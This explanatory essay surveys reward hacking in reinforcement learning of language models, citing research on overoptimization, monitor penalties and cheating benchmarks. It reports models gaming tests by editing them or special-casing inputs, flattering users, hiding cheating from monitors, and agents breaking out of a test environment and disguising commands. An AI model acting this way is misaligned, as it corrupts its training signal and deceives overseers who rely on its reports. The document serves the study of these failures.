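# Can reinforcement learning instil robust good behaviour in AI models despite reward hacking?

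## How does training by reward work, and what is reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system on its own attempts. Each attempt receives a numerical rating, and the training process adjusts the system to make higher-rated attempts more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method late in training. It improves the models' programming and mathematics and shapes their conduct, including how honestly they answer and whether they accept correction.

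The reward measures only part of what the developers want, so a model can learn to increase it in ways they didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. It casts doubt on the idea of teaching good conduct by reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour increases the reward, whether that is honesty or cheating.

### From predicting text to earning reward

Developers begin by pretraining a language model, which means feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and training it to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not behave like an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training models by reward, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. It may well reply with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions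 in its training text usually come in lists.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. At each position in an example, training raises the probability of the token the writer used. This takes little compute and is stable. In one of Verma's runs, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. But imitation teaches a model what good answers look like without teaching it what makes them good. Verma fine-tuned a model on records of people who searched the web, saw that the results were thin, and searched again with a better query. Given a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma argues that more examples would not have fixed this, because nobody can demonstrate every situation and even a perfect imitator is only as good as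 the people it imitates.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and receives scores for them, instead of learning from examples. Nobody has to show it how to reach a good result, as long as there is a way to recognise one.

In practice, developers mix these stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model. The company fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again (partly on selected outputs from the model itself), then applied a second round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. That last round barely changed the scores for mathematics and code, but added about 25 and 17 points on two benchmarks of how well people like the answers. DeepSeek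 also trained another model with no fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its score on a US mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One update, step by step

In one task from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tests, the model must write a function that checks whether one list contains another as an unbroken run. The prompt shows three tests, all on the list [2, 4, 3, 5, 7]. The function should return "no" for [3, 7] (both numbers occur, but not side by side), "yes" for [4, 3], and "no" for [1, 6]. A program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

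Suppose the model makes three attempts. Two are honest, and one of those contains a bug. The third only makes the tests pass.

| Attempt | What the code does | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | Moves along the long list, comparing each stretch with the short one | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Honest but wrong | Checks only that each number in the short list occurs somewhere in the long one | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1.41 |
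| Hack | Answers "yes" if the short list is 4, 3 and "no" to everything else | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.71 |

The last column comes from a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Guo and colleagues used for R1 and Verma used for nearly every run in the book. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

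Here the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the change in a token's probability, typically about 20% either way, keeps one batch from badly damaging the model. Many runs also penalize the model for drifting too far from the starting model. The adjusted model then writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

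The correct program and the hack receive the same weight because the formula doesn't account for what the trainers wanted or whether the code would work on a fourth list. More generally, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the update always points away from the average failing attempt and towards the average passing one, an average that includes any hacks that pass.

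The size of the update in that proof equals the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is zero when every attempt scores the same. So if the buggy program had passed too, the model would have learned nothing from this group. For the same reason, a model that always passes, half the time by solving the problem and half the time by hacking, gets no update towards solving it honestly.

The problem is worse on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail. If seven of eight attempts are honest failures and one is a hack that passes, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38, so the update makes the model more likely to cheat and less likely to try the task honestly. Gui (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in *Coding or Cheating?*. Across a range of 2026 coding models, attempts to find the official fix instead of working it out were rare on easy problems,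 and more models tended to make them on harder problems. However, Gui studied models that had already been trained, so the link to their training is an inference.

A pass-or-fail reward can strengthen a behaviour only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. When the researchers gave partial credit for getting close, models could learn even behaviour that they almost never showed at the start. The limit applies to good behaviour as much as to bad. For example, if a model never admits ignorance, an all-or-nothing reward for doing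 so has nothing to strengthen.

### Where the reward comes from

The reward is the number that the training process assigns to a model's output, and the grader is whatever assigns it. Four kinds of grading are common:

- Human preferences: people compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
- Learned reward models: a neural network trained on many such comparisons predicts which answers people would prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward.
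- Automatic tests: a program checks the result, by running code against tests or matching a mathematical answer.
- Model-graded rubrics: another language model scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Developers often combine fixed rules with reward models. For R1, Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to check correctness and format, and added a reward model in the later round of training on helpfulness and harmlessness.

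All four produce a proxy reward, which is the reward the process actually computes, as distinct from what the trainers want. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between the two to compression. People want many things from an answer (truth, tone, safety and so on), but a grader reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours end up with the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument can both earn full marks from a grader that checks only the final line. Flattery doesn't affect automatic tests, but they still check only what somebody thought to check. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%.

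### Reward hacking

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but without needing to finish the race, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

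The game's score was the proxy reward, but the trainers wanted the race finished. The reappearing targets were the loophole, meaning a flaw in the task or grader. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing what the trainers intended. Gui lists the familiar forms in coding models: editing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a signal that reports success.

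The definition covers systems with no intent to cheat, such as the boat, which had no concept of a race. Some researchers use a stricter formal definition, which Wang and colleagues also cite, under which reward hacking occurs only if raising the proxy reward lowers performance on the real goal. The looser definition is more useful for language models, because a hack on a coding task is a problem even if the model gets no worse at honest programming.

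A loophole does not always lead to growing exploitation, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Nobody planted these flaws. Zhang then trained small models on a weak test suite and, for one of them, inspected all 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed a tougher set. Nearly half had real bugs. Yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not rise over 400 training steps, and the models had already been making the same mistakes before training. The models were rewarded for errors but do not seem to have learned to seek them out. They were very small, with about a hundredth or less of the parameters of a leading system, and the tasks were short, so the result is only a limited reason not to assume the worst.

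### Two questions, and the meaning of "robust"

Whether reward can teach good behaviour depends on whether the intended behaviour earns the most reward in training and, if it does, whether what the model learned carries over to new situations.

In the boat race, the reward was at fault, because circling the lagoon earned more reward than racing. Training can also go wrong when the reward is fine. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin, which always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which was the intended behaviour on every training level and earned full reward. Seeking the coin and running right scored the same, so the reward did not favour either one, but the difference matters once the coin is somewhere else.

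Honesty poses the same problem. A model that earns reward for honest answers might become honest, or it might learn to work out what its grader approves of, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two can look identical while a competent grader is scoring the answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader would not solve this problem, because the model will also act when nobody is grading.

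Models can also carry bad behaviour over from training to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, some training exercises in which the model operates a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company removed the faulty exercises from future runs. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in much broader ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

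Good behaviour is robust if it is broad, does not depend on a grader watching, and lasts. Breadth is the easiest to measure. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic conversations, then tested the model on 53 benchmarks that differed from the training material. To test whether the behaviour would last, they used prompts that urged the model to take on a harmful character, and they fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. Behaviour without a grader is harder to study, because every test is a kind of grading and a capable model may recognise it as one. A model could pass tests of honesty in medicine, law and code but be honest only when it suspects that someone is checking.

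## Why do imperfect rewards get exploited?

A flaw in the reward does harm only if some behaviour scores higher than it deserves and training leads the model to it. A theorem from 2022 shows that such behaviour exists for almost any proxy reward. Whether the model learns it depends on how strongly training optimises the reward, where the grader makes mistakes and what the model already tends to do.

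### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking a strict formal definition, which compares policies. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that it ranks in the wrong order:

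proxy(A) > proxy(B), but true(A) < true(B)

A policy's proxy score is the average total reward it earns from the grader, and its true score is what it would earn if the reward captured exactly what the trainers want. The proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the true score.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Policy A cleans the attic, and policy B cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The proxy is hackable because it scores A above B, 1 to 0, even though B is worth 2 points to the owner and A only 1.

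Leaving something out of the reward doesn't always make it exploitable. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no fixed plan can beat another on the proxy and be worse for the owner, because the missing room is worth no more than either of the others. But this no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both measures. One that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the first robot scores higher on the proxy even though it does less for the owner.

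The main theorem shows that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every possible assignment of probabilities to actions, a proxy that ranks some policies above others is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The theorem excludes the case where the true reward ranks all policies equally.) The theorem holds because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes each reward function like an evenly tilted surface. Unless the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward tilt in exactly the same direction, some small change in behaviour increases the proxy reward while reducing the true reward.

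The theorem still applies if we ignore bad policies, which training should avoid anyway. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set, which is all the proof requires.

The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where, according to the paper, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, noting that the guarantee fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. This is always so when there are only two policies, and a proxy can then only rank them as the true reward does, rank them equally or reverse their order. More importantly, even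 where the guarantee holds, the trainers' own proxy may still be hackable. For infinite sets that lack room for small changes in every direction, it remains an open question when an unhackable proxy exists. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that allows an unhackable proxy and another that doesn't.

Language models probably resemble the pessimistic case more than the finite one, because training adjusts their probabilities continuously. However, the theorem's standard is very strict, since one pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever find them. For example, a policy that solved climate change but neglected the dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated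 Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and argues that hacking should mean that true reward falls below some threshold. So the theorem rules out a proof that a realistic proxy is safe for every possible behaviour, but trainers can't use it to predict how much damage to expect.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimizing against learned reward models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores instead. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized GPT-3-style language models against the smaller ones. At first, both the true score and the smaller model's score (the proxy)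 rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the true score fell, which the paper calls over-optimization.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any change to the model. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. The true score followed a slightly different curve in each case:

best-of-n: true score = d(a − b·d)

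reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b·log d)

The score is zero for the starting model. The coefficient a measures the benefit of optimization, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers from the optimized model, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the starting model. If nothing has changed, d is zero. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2.

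With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these values:

| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, returns to the starting model's level at d = 10, and falls below it after that. These coefficients are only for illustration. To reach d = 5 by best-of-n, a model would have to write roughly 200 billion answers to each prompt. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

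Simple random error in the proxy would not explain why true quality fell. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus random error. Picking the highest-scoring answer then partly means picking a lucky error, and if the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues show that with well-behaved noise of this kind, true quality lags behind the proxy but never declines. Since quality did decline, the proxy's errors must have been worse than this. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to unfamiliar outputs. Strong optimization pushes a model towards answers that were rare in the grader's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

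Larger reward models and ones trained on more comparisons led to higher true scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best true score at nearly the same distance from the original model, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true scores. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but both were tiny by current standards and wrote single answers instead of acting in an environment that they could tamper with.

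Some methods train a model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. But nobody had still worked out how far it is safe to optimize with a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up that problem, noting that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clear law for its effect.

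A model doesn't always have to change much to find an exploit, though. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on small text-based games with a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In one, a boat race much like CoastRunners, GPT-5-mini had no training on the game but still stepped on and off a single rewarded tile instead of going round the circuit. When they trained smaller open models on the visible reward, the gap between the visible and hidden scores widened. They argue that this happened because the models were already good enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and settled into it before trying anything safer.

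### The penalty on drifting

If quality falls with distance, an obvious remedy is to charge for distance. Many training runs therefore maximize

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the model near behaviour on which the grader's judgements are more likely to be reliable.

The outcome depends heavily on λ. If the proxy score in the example rises by 1 for each unit of d, and the KL divergence is d², then the score minus the penalty peaks at d = 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, the model stops at d = 5, where true quality also peaks. With λ = 0.05, it continues to d = 10 and loses the entire gain in quality. The right λ depends on b, which the trainers can't learn from the proxy, so they need an independent measure of true quality.

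Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point, but at any given distance, true quality was about the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy score was higher with it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Even so, there is no reason to expect a drift penalty to remove an exploit that the starting model already uses, like GPT-5-mini's in the boat race.

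The penalty may also make exploitation harder for a human reader to spot. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2026 replication study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that KL penalties caused unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes out don't reflect how it reached its answer.

### Punishing what the monitor catches

Developers can also penalise bad behaviour directly, by having a monitor look for violations and deducting reward when it finds one. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Bengio, Metger and Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions. The agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation.

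Suppose success is worth 10 points. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and breaking the rules succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor catches 30% of violations and deducts 15 points for each one it catches.

| Monitor | Honest work | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 30%, deducts 15 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 |
| Catches 30%, deducts 20 | 4 | 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 3 |
| Catches 15%, deducts 20 | 4 | 9 − 0.15 × 20 = 6 |

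At first, rule-breaking earns slightly more reward on average than honest work. Raising the deduction to 20 reverses this. But if the agent gets better at evasion and halves the monitor's detection rate, rule-breaking earns more than it did at the start. Honest work earns more only while the chance of detection times the deduction exceeds 5, the difference between the average reward for rule-breaking before deductions (9) and for honest work (4). On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, that product has to exceed 8.

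Bengio, Metger and Baum conclude that when violations are rewarded, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the developers want. More training can then make the agent less safe by making it better at evasion. They think a better monitor helps but still leaves developers in a contest where even one loss might be unacceptable.

They similarly argue that reward can favour motivated reasoning, which works backwards to justify a choice, even if no grader reads the reasoning. This is because GRPO reinforces a successful attempt as a whole, including any sentence that explained why the rule didn't apply. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports a related experiment, in which researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded behaviour contrary to a written set of principles and had another model rate how genuine the trained models'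 reasoning was. Motivated reasoning increased during training on every task.

The second row of the table, where a bigger deduction restores honesty, is less dependable than it looks. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, which cancels most of the effect of a larger penalty. If eight attempts all succeed and the monitor catches one of them breaking a rule, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the deduction is 15 points or 1,500. Training reinforces those other seven, including any violations the monitor missed. *TAP* (2026) tested larger penalties by multiplying negative rewards by 4 or 8 for agents that could check before taking a risky action. Most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked first. A monitor that dominates the reward can also make evasion the main thing the model learns, according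 to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

A penalty for cheating can also appear to work when it has only led the agent to hide its cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in secret or report that a task is impossible. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, and the agent loses 0.2 points for honest effort, nothing for cheating openly and 0.1 points for hiding a cheat. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and the agent gets no reward for a cheat that is caught. Open cheating then earns 0.2 points on average and hidden cheating earns 0.6. Honest work earns 0.8 if the task is solvable, so the agent works honestly when it is confident of a solution, but it cheats in secret when it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above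 25%. The monitor raises far fewer alarms than before, so the developers may well believe that they have solved the problem. On tasks that really are impossible, the agent would do better to report this only if the monitor caught more than 90% of hidden cheating.

In Hochberg's model, developers can avoid this in two other ways. They can fix the loophole so that cheating earns nothing whether or not the monitor detects it, or they can reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward for such a report would have to be more than 0.6, with spot checks to discourage false reports.

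Economists have a more optimistic answer, which is to inspect rarely and punish heavily. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) proves that random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will be audited, and the punishment can be larger than losing the task's reward. In the table's example, a monitor that caught 1% of violations would need a deduction of more than 500 points. But if the agent can erase the evidence easily enough, no punishment will deter it. The remedy also assumes that the agent responds to the size of the punishment, and GRPO weakens that response.

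### What reward favours and what models do

All of these results describe which behaviour would earn the most reward. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, so the model will end up wanting only to avoid getting caught. Bengio (2026), in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, is more careful and offers his explanations as hypotheses. He argues that a system trained by trial and error behaves "as if" it were pursuing whatever earned reward, which makes it useful to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do.

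The bleak conclusion depends on the model sometimes committing violations that the monitor misses, because the two penalties differ only in those cases. A model that never does this during training never receives the extra reward, so training can't reinforce the behaviour. In Hochberg's own simulations, under a training rule closer to real practice than the main model's, concealed cheating that was very rare at first didn't always spread before the run ended. Zhang's small coding models likewise didn't learn to seek out the errors their tests rewarded.

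Capable agents do try such things. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many were looking for the answers or for details of how the scorer worked. Their incentives fit the analysis. Gans and Holden point out that the grader gave credit only for a correct answer and that the agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, so on a task with no legitimate solution, breaking in was never worse than stopping. According to Hochberg, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

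The agents also disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Hochberg says the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor caused the concealment. It does show that agents can disguise their actions, which such training would reward. Hochberg also cites a more direct test by Baker and colleagues, in which a reasoning model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

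A tendency to cheat can be easy to switch off. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of the models each cheated in at least 70% of cases. When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification took priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 episodes, and in all but one episode the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. Models determined to pass the tests regardless of instructions would have ignored that sentence, but these models might have obeyed it because they had learned to work out what their grader would reward.

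Evidence on what models come to pursue is mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues reported a reward-seeking effect, but when vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear. Whether models pursue reward itself may matter less for safety than it seems. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that OpenAI's o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, and thinks its goal is to "solve the task", at least in some coding contexts. But the commenter adds that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and can include tampering with the tests. A model that pursued tasks in that sense at all costs would be unsafe for much the same reasons as one that pursued reward.

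## Which kinds of reward are most easily exploited?

Self-assessment is the easiest reward to exploit, because a model can give itself full marks. Human approval and model-graded rubrics are harder to exploit, but a persuasive or padded answer can score well on both without being right. Persuasive writing doesn't affect automatic tests, but a model that can edit the tests or find the expected answers may not need to solve the problem. This ranking is rough, since researchers have measured each kind of reward with different models and tasks. The details also matter a great deal. For example, changing the instructions may take the same model from cheating on most tasks to cheating on almost none.

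### Human approval

When people rate answers, the reward measures how good an answer seems to them. Agreement, praise and a confident tone can all improve the rating without making the answer more accurate or useful. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features", because they survive the compression of many human preferences into one number. These traits are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to amplify them.

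The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users noticed that it praised and agreed with almost anything. The company acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI said that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

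OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. The user trial was unlikely to detect it, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers.

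Rewarding approval can also reinforce persuasive mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models with a typical imperfect reward to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

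The researchers then repeated the training, rewarding only correct answers and fully working programs. This had fewer side effects. On the questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. So the persuasion came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. But this remedy requires knowing the right answers, and developers rely on human approval mainly for tasks where they don't know them.

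### Automatic tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit automatic tests, using coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly. The researchers took problems from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5, or the suite might include one test for each value. The models were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed must have cheated.

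GPT-5's results varied enormously with the task and the instructions:

| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, one wrong test | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Loose instructions | 92% |
| Short problems, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Large projects, one wrong test | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Large projects, contradictory tests | Loose instructions | 66% |
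| Large projects, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Large projects, contradictory tests | Strict instructions and a way to hand the task to a human | 9% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping its code to pass. They almost eliminated cheating on the short problems but made only a modest difference in large projects. In those projects, letting the model end the task by asking for human help worked much better than the strict instructions for OpenAI's models, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

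Models cheated in four ways. Some rewrote the tests, and others added special cases for the test inputs. Some created objects that counted as equal to whatever the test compared them with. The rest kept a record of earlier calls so that the same input could produce different answers. Claude models mostly edited the tests. Making the test files read-only was therefore particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't prevent the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also worsened performance on honest tasks.

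Zhong and colleagues also used Claude models as monitors. These caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% in large projects, where a model could give a plausible excuse, such as compatibility with older software. Penalizing bad reasoning is an unreliable alternative, because it can teach a model to hide the reasoning rather than abandon it.

These models date from 2025. Later models seem to cheat less, but cheating is still not rare. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of a set of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5%. An instruction not to hack lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview.

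Impossible tasks show what a model does in the unusual case where cheating is the only way to pass. Anthropic has also measured how often cheating succeeds in actual training. In a large group of coding exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of attempts at a task, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. The monitoring model flagged attempted cheating far more often, at roughly 20–28% for every model on the exercises they had in common, although whether such an attempt is really bad behaviour often depends on the context.

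Most attempts earned nothing, which is encouraging, but training runs are large enough for a small percentage to matter. In a million attempts, a rate of 0.06% would produce 600 rewarded cheats.

The computer-use exercises, some of which had rewarded guessing credentials, were much easier to exploit. An audit found that around half of them either rewarded hacking or had loopholes the model could exploit. Anthropic had looked for loopholes beforehand, but it relied partly on older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. Unless developers search more thoroughly for each new model, it may be able to exploit exercises that its predecessor couldn't.

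Models may keep looking for shortcuts even where none exist. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, including Linux, after removing the official fixes and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history and then the rest of the machine.

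Gui found that models searched for somebody else's solution more often on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. This may be because the two kinds of cheating require different amounts of understanding. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut can require understanding a complicated project, because the model still has to make the tests pass. Searching for somebody else's solution requires much less understanding, and a model has most reason to do it when it has failed to find its own.

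There is also evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to cheating on tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero exploited loopholes substantially more often on the same tasks. The two models share a base, but V3 had its own further training after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The examples a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning also matter. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating in 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples led to severe hacking once reinforcement learning began.

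### Model-graded rubrics

Medical advice and essays can't be checked with a test suite, so developers often have a model grade them against a rubric instead. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Developers also use rubrics to reward traits such as honesty. Rewards based on written principles depend on a model's judgement too.

A rubric reward can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models not used in training checked the grades.

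At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed within 15–21% | Stayed within 19–28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, almost two thirds of the model's apparent new successes were false. Before training, this grader had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, against 92% for the stronger one. The weak grader went on to give about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one. Repeating the medical training with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, produced the same pattern. The harm also showed on HealthBench, a separate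 medical benchmark, where the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

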